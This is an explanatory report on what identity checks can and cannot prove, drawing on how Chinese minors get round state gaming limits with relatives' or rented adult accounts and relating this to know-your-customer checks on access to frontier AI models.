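# Identity checks on AI access and the borrowed-account problem seen in China's game limits

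## What an identity check proves and what it leaves open

An identity check compares a person's claimed identity with a document, a database or a face. Chinese game companies use these checks to find out which players are children, because the state allows minors only a few hours of online play a week. More recently, AI companies have begun to check some customers before giving them access to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. People can sometimes get past both kinds of check by using someone else's genuine account or papers, a practice with a much longer history in Chinese games than in AI services.

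The simplest case is borrowing within a household. *A Study of China's Censorship and Its Evasion* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 35 young Chinese gamers who had got round the limits as minors. One described classmates who lived with their grandparents while their parents worked in other cities. The grandparents had never heard of the addiction prevention system (the software in Chinese games that identifies minors and limits their playing time and spending), and the children easily got hold of the grandparents' identity cards. When a game also required a face scan, the interviewee said, grandparents were "happy to help".

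If a grandmother's name and ID number match the official records and the camera shows her live face, the check has worked as designed by confirming that an adult holds the account. The limit still fails if a child then picks up the phone and plays.

Nothing in the grandmother's case depends on games, so the same thing could in principle happen with an identity check on access to an AI model. How much it would matter is harder to say, and depends on what the check establishes and what the provider wants from it. The *verified holder* is the person or organisation whose identity the provider checked when the account opened, and the *actual user* is whoever is using the account at a given moment.

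### Validation, verification and authentication

The clearest public vocabulary for what an identity check proves comes from the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST finalised the fourth revision in July 2025. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, and private companies may adopt them. Neither Chinese game companies nor AI developers have to follow them, but the distinctions they draw apply to both.

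An identity check must first establish that the claimed identity is real. The enrolment volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) splits this into resolution and validation. Resolution means collecting enough details to pick out one person among everyone the service deals with. Validation means confirming that the document is authentic and that its details match an authoritative source.

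An applicant may present a real identity that belongs to someone else. Verification tries to rule this out by confirming that the person presenting the document is the person it was issued to. This usually means comparing the person's face with the photograph on the document, often along with a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a picture or recording, is in front of the camera. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks some users for a selfie for this purpose, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. The NIST guidelines refer to resolution, validation and verification together as *identity proofing*. It normally happens once and ends with an account that the provider ties to one or more ways of logging in, such as a password or a device that holds a cryptographic key.

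Every later visit depends on *authentication*, for which *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels. The lowest accepts a single factor such as a password, the middle one requires two different factors, and the highest requires two factors including a key that nobody can export from its device. The levels give basic, high and very high confidence that the person logging in *controls* the password or device tied to the account. The service can only infer that this person is also the verified holder, and the inference is good as long as holders keep their passwords and devices to themselves.

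The guidelines' protections at every level are meant to resist theft and "are not intended to protect against willful disclosure" by the account's owner. Very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. When a holder colludes with an attacker, Temoshok and colleagues write, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". Responsibility for not sharing falls on the holder, who in these cases is the person doing the sharing.

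Repeated face checks reduce doubt about who is using an account, but they don't remove it. In September 2021, an account registered to a 60-year-old defeated all five opponents in a match of Honour of Kings, a mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent. The South China Morning Post reported that the match took place at 3 a.m. and that people online suspected the player was a child. Tencent investigated for three days and found that the account had passed the game's face check 17 times since March. Reports of its conclusion differ. Fortune (2021) reported that Tencent could not say definitively who had been playing, while Global Times' *Tencent says midnight game player was 60 years old, not teenager* (2021) reported that Tencent had found the player was 60. The disagreement is understandable because the passed checks are evidence about who faced the camera each time, but they don't establish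 who was holding the phone between checks.

### Invented, stolen, borrowed and bought identities

People can defeat this kind of check in four ways, which differ mainly in whose identity they use and whether that person has agreed.

An *invented identity*, one that belongs to nobody, worked in the earlier years of China's game limits because game companies had no database of real identities to check entries against, according to one gamer interviewed by Feng and colleagues. Two others said that companies applying the newest rules now catch made-up names and numbers. Better validation is the remedy for invented identities, and it seems to have worked.

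A *stolen identity* belongs to a real person who has not agreed to its use. Validation alone will pass it because the document is genuine. Verification is more likely to catch it, because the thief's face doesn't match the document and a liveness check makes a photograph of the victim less useful. Under the guidelines, the provider also sends a notice to an address it has confirmed, so that the victim learns of an account opened in their name.

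A *borrowed credential* is a genuine account or identity document that someone other than the holder uses, with the holder's consent or through the holder's trust. That trust can be vague. One interviewee's parents always handed over their identity details without asking why, since everything online in China seemed to require them. A *bought identity* is one that the user pays for, outright or by the hour, regardless of how the holder lost it. This category overlaps with theft. Feng and colleagues note that some identities on sale come from their owners, willingly or under pressure, and others from thieves and scammers.

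None of the improvements described so far would stop a willing lender. A stricter test of the document's security features would pass because the lender's card is genuine, and a better face comparison would pass because the face is the lender's. Even NIST's strictest level, which requires the applicant to appear in person before a trained agent and give a biometric sample, would pass a grandmother who is willing to make the trip. The notice of enrolment wouldn't help either, because it goes to her and she already knows about the enrolment.

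Temoshok and colleagues list seven threats to enrolment, including automated sign-ups, forged documents and fake video feeds, but not a person who willingly completes the check for someone else. The closest is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a legitimate applicant into completing the check or handing over documents, for instance by posing as an employer. The suggested remedies include training staff to notice coercion or distress and warning the public about common schemes. These remedies depend on the applicant objecting once they learn the truth, so they do little to stop someone who already knows it and has agreed to help.

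Proofing is meant to establish who the applicant is, and it does so correctly even when the account is later lent. Because the lending happens after the check, any technical remedy has to work after it too. TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025) reports that Tencent re-checks accounts it suspects of being rented out, giving the user three minutes to verify on the device in question or face restrictions. Such a check makes lending less convenient because the lender must be available repeatedly, not just once. That may be a nuisance for a stranger who rents out accounts, but it may not be for a grandparent in the next room.

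Sharing logins is also ordinary, which limits how hard a provider can push against it. Some makers of login software now encourage customers to share login keys as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. An employer can manage its staff's devices so that keys never leave approved machines, but according to Temoshok and colleagues, services open to the general public currently have no comparable control. If that carries over to AI, a company with an account at an AI developer is better placed than the developer to know which employee is using it.

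### What stands behind an AI account

People reach AI models in several ways, and the difference between account holder and user varies among them. A consumer typing into a chat window is in much the same position as a gamer. An *API* (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers without anyone needing to be present. The software attaches the account's secret key, and the provider charges that account for the work.

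Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) state in the main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on a person's behalf. The authentication volume does cover access tokens, which are similar to API keys and let an application act for someone who has logged in. Under the guidelines, a service must not treat an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, since the token may stay valid long after they have left.

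A business may build a product on a model's API and serve thousands of its own customers through one account, which mostly doesn't happen with games. The verified holder is then the business, and the AI company doesn't know who the actual users are, though nobody has necessarily broken a rule. A mismatch between holder and user is at least suspicious on a game account, but it may be intended on an API account, so a provider can't simply shut down every account that has one.

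A *cloud account* lets a customer use computing power, and often ready-made software and models, on machines in the provider's data centres. Someone who wants to train or run a large model can use one instead of buying chips. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that this gives regulators an advantage. A government cannot recall a chip after export, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can restrict or cut off access at any time. The advantage weakens if the provider is wrong about who the customer is, because a person whose account is closed may have another.

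*Know-your-customer*, or KYC, is a duty or practice, taken from banking, of establishing who a customer is before and while serving them. US banks need procedures that let them form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, which is a lower standard than certainty. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites this rule in discussing the registration of AI agents. KYC can also cover much more than identity. The version for large-scale computing in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would include documents on the customer's planned AI projects and continued monitoring of use. Many AI services do less. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes full regulatory KYC from the more modest practice of authenticating each API account and keeping request logs that the platform can link to it.

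### What a borrowed credential damages

Whether borrowing an account defeats an identity check depends on the check's purpose. Four purposes are common, and a company may have several at once.

Borrowed credentials do the most damage to *exclusion*, which aims to keep certain people out altogether, such as minors outside the permitted hours or a company under sanctions. A single borrowed credential completely defeats the rule for whoever borrows it, but the rule still stops those who can't find a lender. Its success therefore depends heavily on how many of the excluded know an adult or company willing to lend a credential, and children tend to know several adults.

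*Tracing* means being able to find the responsible person afterwards. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability as one reason for proofing an identity at all, and their example is someone changing the rate at which a dam releases water. An investigator who traces an invented identity finds nobody, and one who traces a stolen identity finds a victim who may know nothing. A borrowed identity leads to somebody who probably knows the actual user, as a grandmother knows who has been playing on her phone. But until an investigator asks that person, the records identify the wrong user. If the identity was bought from a stranger through intermediaries, asking may not help much.

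A check can also help limit how much one person uses. The provider must know when two accounts belong to the same person, so the NIST guidelines call for providers that allow several accounts per person to keep a record linking them. Borrowing undermines this limit. If each verified identity has an allowance of *q*, a person who controls *k* identities can use up to *kq*, though the total across *N* verified identities still cannot exceed *Nq*. A provider that mainly wants to protect its capacity may therefore tolerate some borrowing, but one that worries about what a single person could do with a large amount of use cannot. China's game limits are easier to evade than the formula suggests, because they apply only to minors and a child can escape them by borrowing a single adult's account.

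The remaining purpose is to make abuse harder and more expensive. Borrowed accounts undermine this purpose least, at least when the abuse requires many accounts. NIST's lowest level of identity proofing is partly meant to stop automated enrolment, where software opens accounts in bulk. Once every account needs a real person, someone who wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand people or pay somebody who has, while someone who wants one account needs only one person willing to help. NIST accepts much the same trade-off for phones that receive login codes, saying that providers should let a family share a phone but may cap the number of accounts tied to it.

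## How China's games check a player's age

Since 2007 the Chinese government has changed both the hours when people under 18 may play and the way game companies check a player's age, but rarely at the same time. For several years companies had to apply the limits without a reliable way to identify players under 18.

### The limits from 2007 to 2026

The first national system reduced minors' rewards for long sessions but did not lock them out of games. In March 2007 the General Administration of Press and Publication (新闻出版总署, 2007), then the press regulator, and seven other official bodies ordered game companies to adopt the system, which came into use on 16 July. A minor earned experience points, equipment and virtual money at the normal rate for the first three hours of accumulated play, at half that rate for the next two, and not at all after that. The count reset once the player had spent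 a total of five hours offline. A minor could therefore earn at most four hours' worth of progress before each reset. The regulator defended the three-hour allowance partly by pointing out that a game of Go takes two or three hours.

In 2010, interim measures from the Ministry of Culture legally required players to register under their real names. At the time, the ministry shared the supervision of games with the press regulator. Tencent's *Outline*, a guide for game developers, describes the requirement as registering with a valid identity document before logging in to any game. The measures lapsed in 2019, after the press regulator had taken over the ministry's role, according to *万流归海 新章重塑*, a law firm's commentary (许, 何 and colleagues, 2023).

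In October 2019 the press regulator, by then called the National Press and Publication Administration, issued a notice barring companies from serving minors between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. (published in English by AppInChina, 2019). At other times minors could play for 1.5 hours a day, or three hours on statutory holidays. Children under 8 could spend nothing, those aged 8 to 15 could spend up to 200 yuan a month with any one company, and those aged 16 and 17 up to 400 yuan. Anyone could try a game for an hour without registering, once every 15 days on the same device. The notice placed all the duties on companies. Xiao, in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, welcomed this because companies have far more bargaining power than their users.

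Accounts differ on how much weekly play the 2019 limits allowed. Feng and colleagues give 10.5 hours, or 1.5 hours a day for seven days. Xiao (2021), in a second update, counts weekends as holidays and gets 13.5 hours. The notice refers to statutory holidays, so the lower figure looks right for an ordinary week.

The revised Law on the Protection of Minors took effect on 1 June 2021 and put the night-time ban into statute. According to *China*, a summary of the country's rules on minors' internet and gaming access, Articles 74 and 75 contain the ban and a new requirement that game companies use a unified national electronic identity system to verify that players have registered under their real identities.

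The current hours took effect three months later, on 1 September 2021, and let companies serve minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and statutory holidays. Minors can now play for three hours in an ordinary week, about 71% less than the 10.5 hours allowed before. The regulator's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (available in English from Sabio, 2021) also abolished the anonymous trial and required every online game to connect to the state's verification system.

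Those hours still applied in mid-2026. *China*, reviewed on 15 July 2026, lists the 2021 notice as in force and records no change to it in 2025 or 2026. The main addition is the State Council regulations, in force since January 2024, that require games and other services to offer a "minor mode" and cap spending by age. The press regulator also published a 64-article draft on managing online games in December 2023, but *China* does not list it among the rules in force.

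### Why made-up numbers worked, and why they stopped

Feng and colleagues explain that the 18 characters of a Chinese identity number consist of a six-digit address code, an eight-digit date of birth, a three-digit sequence code and a final check character. A company can therefore work out the holder's age from the number and test whether the number has the right form. But the form is public, and a number can fit it without belonging to anybody. A company can detect such a number only by checking it against a list of the numbers the state has issued and the names that go with them.

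Under the 2007 rules, companies were to sort players by the details they submitted and periodically send the apparent adults' details to the police for verification. Minors, players with irregular details and players who failed the police check would all fall under the limits. The plan also included a lookup service where parents could find out whether their child was playing a particular game, or whether someone else was using the parents' own identity. The service could help parents detect identity borrowing within the family, but only if they suspected it and checked.

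The police check started nationwide only four years later. For *Regulation to fight gaming addiction*, He and Chen (2011) interviewed a 13-year-old, Guo Yuanpeng, who changed the figures in his ID number before each game and so stayed online as long as he liked. From 1 October 2011, a company could treat a player as an adult only if both the name and the ID number matched Ministry of Public Security records. A child who wanted to pass as an adult then needed a real adult's name and number. The 2011 notice, as translated by AppInChina (2011), required companies to apply the limits to anyone who gave a false identity, so a child whose false details failed the check faced the same limits as one who gave real details.

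Even then, Yu Yi, an analyst at the research company Analysys International, told He and Chen that he doubted the change would make much difference, because teenagers could always borrow the details of adults they knew.

Made-up ID numbers still worked in some games after the 2011 reform. The notice exempted mobile games, and many companies were slow to apply the real-name rules. In 2019 the China Consumer Association, a government-backed watchdog, tested 50 popular online games. Shen reported in *Anti-addiction measures in games need to be stricter* that only 17 required players to log in with real names, and that testers passed the check with false numbers in two of those. The other 33 didn't require a real name, which was a far more common failure. Tencent's two biggest titles, Honour of Kings and a mobile version of the shooting game PUBG, were among the 17. According to Shen, technology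 companies had begun to enforce the 2010 requirement more strictly only the year before, after pressure from the authorities.

The national system closed most of the remaining gaps in 2021. By May, Kuhns (2021) was telling developers in *China implements government system for real-name login* that it would soon replace their commercial verification services. The system's question-and-answer handbook, *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户手册*, required companies to verify all existing players again, including those who had already passed a commercial check. A player who failed had to supply new details or lose access. Without this second check, an account opened years earlier with an invented ID number would have kept its adult status indefinitely. In August 2021, the regulator said in an interview carried by Zhengzhou Daily (2021) that every game operating lawfully had connected to the system.

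*20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022), by 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院, tested 20 mobile games and found that all had greatly strengthened their protections for minors. Many of the games still let minors through on rented or bought accounts.

### The national verification system, step by step

When a player registers, the game company sends the state system an internal reference code, the player's name and the player's identity number. The interface specification, 机关服务中心（信息中心）'s *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统接口对接技术规范* (2021), lists three possible results (pass, pending and fail) and a theoretical response time of 300 milliseconds. The request has no field for a photograph, so a pass shows only that the name and number belong together. NIST calls this validation, as distinct from verification, which would confirm that the player is the person named.

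The match also fails for some honest adults. The handbook mentions demobilised soldiers and people changing their name or moving their household registration, whose records may not yet agree with what they enter. It tells companies to collect and keep photographs of these players' documents and of the players holding them. Players from Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and abroad go through the same manual procedure because the automatic check covers only mainland identity cards.

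A pending result means that the system could not find the record in time. The company can ask again for up to 48 hours. Under the handbook, which describes such cases as rare, the player can register, play and pay without the limits in the meantime. The designers evidently preferred to let a few minors through for a day or two rather than lock out adults because of a slow database. This guidance dates from early 2021, before the regulator banned all service to players without real-name registration.

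If the identity check succeeds, the company receives a 38-character code for the player. The first six characters encode the date of birth, and the other 32 are a system-generated identifier. The company uses the date of birth to calculate the player's age and decide whether to label the account as a minor's. This step is simple arithmetic and rarely goes wrong on its own, but it gives the age of the person whose identity was verified, and every later step relies on that age.

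Every company gets the same code for the same person, according to the operating manual, 中宣部机关服务中心（信息中心）'s *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户操作手册* (2021). A minor can't get more playing time by opening a second account with the same platform, because companies have to add up the time on all the accounts under one identity. The system doesn't limit how often one identity card can pass the check, within a game or across games. An adult's card can therefore support any number of accounts, and adding up the hours doesn't restrict play on them because adults have no time limit.

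To count playing time, companies report when each player, adult or minor, logs on and off, normally within three minutes. In mobile games, companies often infer that a player has left when the phone stops sending a regular signal, and the handbook allows an error of five minutes. The state system only collects these reports. It doesn't end sessions or show one company how long a player has spent on another's games.

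Under the 2019 limits, minors could get extra time by playing on several platforms. In early 2021 each platform counted only the time played on it, though the handbook said a count across all platforms would come later. A minor who used *m* platforms could in principle play for 1.5*m* hours on an ordinary day, up to the 14 hours between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. The September 2021 rule mostly removed the problem by allowing play only between 8 and 9 p.m. Using more platforms doesn't extend that hour, and each company can enforce the limit with a clock and a correct age label.

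The central records could in theory help to find borrowed identities, for example where one adult seems to be playing several games at once, but the system's manuals don't describe this use. They do leave some of the detection to companies. The handbook advises caution when someone asks to change the identity attached to an account, because most such requests involve account trading or false details.

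The company alone is responsible for ending a minor's session, and some companies have failed to do so even when the account was correctly labeled as a minor's. In April 2023, inspectors in Xiamen tested a gaming platform between 10:30 and 11:05 p.m. and could play and pay as usual on minors' accounts in three of its games, according to the case report, 厦门市文化市场综合执法支队's *厦门某网络公司在每日二十二时至次日八时向未成年人提供网络游戏服务案*. Minors could therefore play those games at that hour without borrowing an adult's account.

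### Tencent's face checks

The state system does not check the player's face, so in June 2020 Tencent announced face scans for adult accounts that it suspected minors of using. South China Morning Post's *Tencent makes it harder for China’s minors to bypass anti-addiction game limits* reported that the scan could appear when the player logged in or tried to add more than 400 yuan to the account. Under the 2019 notice, 16- and 17-year-olds could spend at most 400 yuan a month, so no minor's account could lawfully make a single payment above that amount.

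Greig (2021), in *Tencent's latest strategy to stop kids playing games late at night*, reported that Tencent began using the scans on late-night players in July 2021. The law already barred minors from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., so any child still playing in those hours was probably using an adult's account, unless the company had failed to apply the ban. Many adults also play late, so night-time activity is weak evidence that a particular player is a child, but it narrows down which accounts to check.

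Under the 2020 rules, Tencent applied the minors' limits to anyone who did not prove they were an adult, so a child gained nothing by declining the face scan. An adult who refused it for privacy reasons, or whose face the software failed to recognise, also got a child's allowance. Adults treated as minors lost much more playing time from September 2021, when the allowance fell to three hours a week.

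Face checks can catch a child who uses an adult's details but can't get the adult to take the scan, which the database match cannot do. But they depend on Tencent suspecting the right accounts, and a child whose playing hours and spending look like an adult's may never be asked for one. A willing adult can also pass the scan for a child.

The 2021 notice requires a real-name match but, as Xiao observed, lets each company choose whether to follow Tencent in using face recognition. The authorities instead targeted vendors who sold or lent accounts to minors. The internet regulator announced a crackdown on them in October 2021, seven weeks after the new hours took effect, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Close Loophole That Lets Kids Beat Online Gaming Limits* (2021).

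## How minors used adults' accounts and identity documents

The October 2021 crackdown targeted vendors, but surveys of minors agree that most who use an adult's identity get it from a relative. Estimates of how many do it range from 14% of heavy players in one survey to more than 80% of parents in another, largely because the researchers asked different people different questions.

### A survey of adults who had played as minors

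The most detailed academic study is by Feng and colleagues, who surveyed young adults a few months after the September 2021 limits took effect. Of the 3,427 respondents, 2,415 counted as having played online games as minors. Of these, 1,786 said the limits had affected them, and 674 had evaded the limits. That is 37.7% of the affected players, or about 28% of everyone who had played as a minor.

The researchers also compared respondents aged 19 or over, who were too old for the 2021 limits, with 18-year-olds, who might have spent a few months under them. Some version of the limits had been evaded by 19.72% of the older group and 20.70% of the 18-year-olds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are well below 37.7% because they are shares of all respondents, including people who had never played.

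Of the respondents who said the limits had affected them, about 29% of the 18-year-olds had evaded them, compared with 44% of the older group. More of the 18-year-olds said they had been affected, at 71.3% compared with 44.4%. The stricter rules may have reached many casual players who didn't care enough to get round them, or evasion may have become harder. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Much of the evasion the 18-year-olds reported probably happened under the old rules, because they had spent so little time under the new ones.

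Feng and colleagues used snowball sampling, passing the survey to friends and contacts and relying partly on participants to pass it on. They also posted it on university message boards and in game chat groups. This is a sensible way to reach people who might not tell a stranger about breaking rules, but the results don't represent young Chinese people in general. About 97% of respondents were students at universities or technical colleges, and nearly 70% were women. About 36% of the male players had evaded the limits, compared with 24% of the female players, so a balanced sample would probably have shown slightly more evasion. The respondents were adults recalling their childhoods, and the researchers accepted anyone up to age 37, so some memories may be more than ten years old.

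The researchers then interviewed 35 of the respondents. Fourteen had rented accounts, 13 had borrowed accounts from adult friends or relatives, and 12 had opened accounts with relatives' identity documents. Some had used several routes, and 21 had also turned to foreign game platforms. The researchers invited only people who had evaded the limits, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each route was among all minors. They give only a rough idea of which routes were popular among those who evaded, because someone who rented an account once counts the same as someone who used a parent's account for years.

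### How many minors use an adult's identity

*Parents help children dodge time limits on online games* (Zhao, 2024) reported that more than 77% of minors in one survey had registered for games with other people's identities. The figure comes from Tong Bicheng's *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告* (2024), a report on children's online spending in county towns and villages. Tong was a 17-year-old school student and an intern at a Beijing legal aid centre for young people.

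Tong collected 1,108 questionnaires in four provinces, almost all from children aged 12 to 17, and tried to persuade teachers to leave the room so that pupils would answer honestly. Of these pupils, 849 (76.6%) had verified their accounts with details other than their own. A parent's details were used by 627, a grandparent's by 142 and another relative's by 64, while 16 had paid an online service to verify the account. The remaining 259 included pupils who didn't play at all, so the share among players must have been higher. Nearly half of the pupils had parents who had worked away from home for more than a month in the past year, so the sample may not represent children in big cities.

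In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), Zhou, Liao and colleagues found far less borrowing. In December 2021 they questioned 430 minors who had played for at least two hours a day before the new limits. Only 14% said they used a family member's identity when the limits stopped them playing, and 3% said they rented accounts. Teachers had told the children and their parents about the study, which may have discouraged some children from admitting to either practice. The limits were also only three months old.

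Rural children were more likely to break the limits. After adjusting for other factors, Zhou and colleagues estimated that urban children had less than half the odds of doing so that rural children had. This is consistent with Tong's high figure but hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view that evasion is more likely among the well educated.

A Beijing News Think Tank survey from the summer of 2024, which Zhao also describes, found that 58.5% of 1,156 parents with children aged 8 to 18 said they had given a child their own details for a game's identity check. The research firm Niko Partners had earlier found a higher figure, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s young video gamers deterred by Beijing’s harsh rules, but loopholes remain* (2022).

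The game industry's association also publishes regular surveys with a market research company. One of these, 伽马数据's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), drew on more than 5,000 questionnaires. The magazine Banyuetan (2025) summarised a December 2025 edition. 郭 (2024), writing for the website of China's national radio, cites another figure from the fifth national survey of minors' internet use.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
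|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy players aged 9 to 18, 2021 | Used a relative's identity when the limits stopped them playing | 14% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Minors who play, 2024 | Used an older relative's account or details to pass three hours a week | 17% | 伽马数据 |
| Minors who play, fifth national survey | Use a parent's account | 32% | 郭 |
| Parents, 2025 | Register the child with the parent's own identity card | 45% | Banyuetan |
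| Parents, 2024 | Gave the child their details for a game's identity check | 58.5% | Zhao |
| Minors who exceeded three hours a week, 2025 | Used an older relative's account or details to do so | over 70% | Banyuetan |
| Pupils in county towns and villages, 2024 | Verified an account with someone else's details | 77% | Tong |
| Parents, 2022 | Lent a child their identity documents to get round the limits | over 80% | South China Morning Post |

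The two industry figures for minors, 17% in 2024 and over 70% in 2025, are shares of different groups, and the two years look much the same when measured on the same basis. The 2024 figure is a share of all minors who play, while the 2025 figure is a share of those who played more than three hours a week. About a quarter of minors played that much in 2024, so the 2024 figure would have been about 69% on the 2025 basis. In 2025, 29% played that much, so about a fifth of all young players used a relative's identity to do so.

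The questions also differ. Tong counted every child who had registered with a parent's details, however little the child played, while the industry surveys counted only those who used an adult's identity to exceed the limit. An industry figure for 2023, which Zhao quotes as 46.5%, combines borrowed identities, accounts that children share with their parents, and rented or bought accounts. The parents' surveys leave out any borrowing that the parents haven't noticed. The share of parents who used their own identity card to register a child seems to have risen from 34% in the 2024 industry survey to 45% in 2025, but Banyuetan's wording suggests the later figure may include parents who would do this and haven't.

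I wouldn't expect one true percentage to emerge from these surveys -- they describe different behaviour in different places.

 

In the surveys that asked minors about several routes, more children used a relative's identity than paid for access. The ratio was about 6 to 1 in Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 7 to 1 in the 2024 industry survey, and about 50 to 1 in Tong's survey. However, Tong asked whose details had verified the account, and so may have missed children who rented one.

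### Why relatives lend

Many parents who knowingly lend their details seem to have their own view of how much play is reasonable. In the 2024 industry survey, 59% of parents said that games were fine as long as the child didn't become addicted, and only 19% banned them completely. Asked why children play, parents most often chose stress relief, boredom and the influence of other people. 伽马数据 suggests that such beliefs lead some parents to hand over their details, which is plausible, but the survey didn't collect the lenders' reasons. Some parents may also lend to avoid arguments at home, since 51% worried that strict control would make conflict worse. A month after the 2021 limits began, South China Morning Post's *China’s tighter video game restrictions spring a few leaks* (2021) reported that some children were pressing their parents to hand over their identity cards.

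The permitted hour is also inconvenient. Wang Yufen, a grandmother in Beijing whose two granddaughters use her identity, told Zhao that the girls usually spend 8 to 9 p.m. on homework, music practice or playing outside with friends. They have more time for games before bed or during the day at weekends. More than half of the minors in Tong's survey said they would be willing to register with their own details if they could play for nine hours a week without the fixed time slot. Some of the demand for adults' identities therefore comes from the rule's strictness, and more minors might register honestly if it were looser.

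A parent who knowingly lends their identity doesn't always give up control. One of Feng and colleagues' interviewees had an account under his father's identity and phone number, and needed his father's help whenever he wanted to log in. His father could therefore still set his own limit on play, even though the state's limit had failed.

Other relatives don't know what their details are used for. Tong interviewed 81 young players who had used a relative's details, and 72 said the relative didn't know they were being used for gaming. Most had got the adult's help under a pretext, often a made-up request from school, which parents tend not to question. The relatives who helped willingly were mostly older siblings or cousins close to the child in age, many of whom played games themselves.

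This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which around half of parents say they lend knowingly. Tong's pupils often had parents working far away, which makes deception easier, and parents who don't know they were deceived can't report it in a survey. Some adults whom children believe they have fooled may also know and tolerate it. In the 2025 industry survey, 26% of parents said they knew their child had secretly used a relative's identity or account.

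郭 reports that an 11-year-old boy in Shijiazhuang registered for a game with the identity number of his great-grandfather, who had died two years earlier and would have been 100. The identity check accepted the number. An employee of a leading game company told 郭 that one of its games, popular with children, had required a face check since April 2024 from anyone registering as over 70.

In 2025 Tencent added a tool that lets parents temporarily limit playing time on their own accounts or trigger a face check if they suspect a child is using one. This should help parents who didn't know their children were borrowing their accounts.

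### The trade in rented and bought accounts

Strangers rent accounts to minors. The trade is older than the 2021 limits, and South China Morning Post's *Fake IDs and smartphone arcades* had already described a cottage industry created by demand from young gamers. In October 2021, Caixin found accounts for well-known games offered for 3 yuan (about $0.47) an hour or 30 yuan a day. Feng and colleagues give a similar hourly price and call it extremely affordable even for minors.

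That is true of an occasional evening, but regular use adds up. Ten hours a week at 3 yuan an hour comes to about 130 yuan a month, and fewer than one in ten of Tong's respondents spent at least 100 yuan a month on games. Using a relative's identity is free, which probably explains much of the gap between the two routes.

None of these studies interviewed the account owners, so the rental price is the best clue to their motives. Renting out an account for four otherwise idle hours a day at 3 yuan an hour brings in about 360 yuan a month, before any intermediary takes a share.

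Some vendors were renting out accounts more than 100,000 times a month, according to China Daily's *Efforts sought to curb minors' online addiction* (2023). Nobody can tell from that figure how many children rented accounts, because adults rent them too. Feng and colleagues mention people who want to vary their gaming experience and trainers who need accounts for their work. Almost all the listings that Caixin saw carried a notice barring minors from buying, but a notice alone can't prevent them from doing so.

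Game companies' user agreements generally forbid renting or trading accounts without permission. Two legal experts told China Daily that supplying accounts to minors was illegal, and one of them, the lawyer Zhu Jie, thought vendors could be committing the crime of operating an illegal business. In 2021, almost all Chinese game companies and platforms signed an industry convention to prevent minors from renting accounts. 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院 tested mobile games in 2022 and judged that the problem had eased only slightly.

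Game companies have since acted against advertisements for adult accounts as well as the accounts themselves. Besides re-checking accounts it suspects of being rented out, Tencent suspends or bans accounts that advertise rentals and has opened a channel for reporting sellers. NetEase, another large game company, told 伽马数据 that during a school-holiday campaign in 2024 it had more than 10,000 listings for adult accounts removed from other companies' sites. In the same campaign, it acted against 3.8 million accounts with abnormal registrations. These are NetEase's own figures, and they don't show how much of the trade continued.

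One of Feng and colleagues' interviewees believed that some platforms deliberately leave gaps because they profit from young players, and the state news agency Xinhua made a similar accusation in 2020. The 2024 industry report counters that minors aren't profitable enough to justify this, since 59% of young players had spent nothing on games in the past year. The industry has an obvious interest in making this argument, and its figures for individual companies are weak evidence because a child using an adult's account normally appears in a company's records as an adult.

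A child who loses access to a parent's account can also turn to a seller for another. A 13-year-old girl in Ningbo secretly used her mother's identity card to register for an adults-only romance game and spent more than 7,000 yuan in late 2025, according to 网易's *13岁女孩沉迷乙游,三个月刷掉家长近三万*. When her mother took the account back, the girl bought another that a seller had already verified.

Minors who buy access risk being cheated. Feng and colleagues' interviewees described sellers who took the money and disappeared, and others who handed over an account and later reclaimed it from the game company. Sellers can reclaim an account because it is still registered under their identity, which the child needed to get around the limits. Advertisements in game chats also promised to lift the limits but led to pages that stole players' passwords, virtual items and sometimes whole accounts. The study doesn't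 count these losses. A child who complained to the game company would presumably have to admit to breaking its rules, so many cases may go unreported.

### What families lose, and who pays

The largest documented cost to the adults is money. A child using an adult's identity avoids the spending cap as well as the time limit, and many children also have access to a relative's phone or payment password. In a 2023 case described on the Wujin district government's website, a nine-year-old living with grandparents in Shanxi used an old phone on which the father had once verified his identity. The child spent more than 10,000 yuan from the grandfather's bank card in about three months. The mother gave up her job in another city to look after the child at home.

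Such disputes increasingly end up in court. The Beijing Internet Court received 43 cases in 2023 in which minors sought refunds from game companies, and 296 in the first quarter of 2024, according to 郭. 刘 (2025) reports that over three years the court concluded nearly 700 cases about minors' spending on games and livestreams, with an average of more than 80,000 yuan in dispute. Not all of these cases involved a borrowed identity, and families who lost small sums are unlikely to have sued, so the average is a poor guide to the typical loss.

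A draft industry standard from May 2024 would make a company fully liable for a minor's excess spending if it had not connected to the state's verification system or had failed to apply the spending caps. If the company had protections but a guardian helped the child get around them, or failed to supervise, the draft suggests the company bear 30% to 70% of the loss and the guardian the rest. The family of the boy who used his great-grandfather's number asked for a full refund of nearly 6,000 yuan, and the company offered 4,700 yuan after more than three months of negotiation.

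## Whether the game limits reduced playing time

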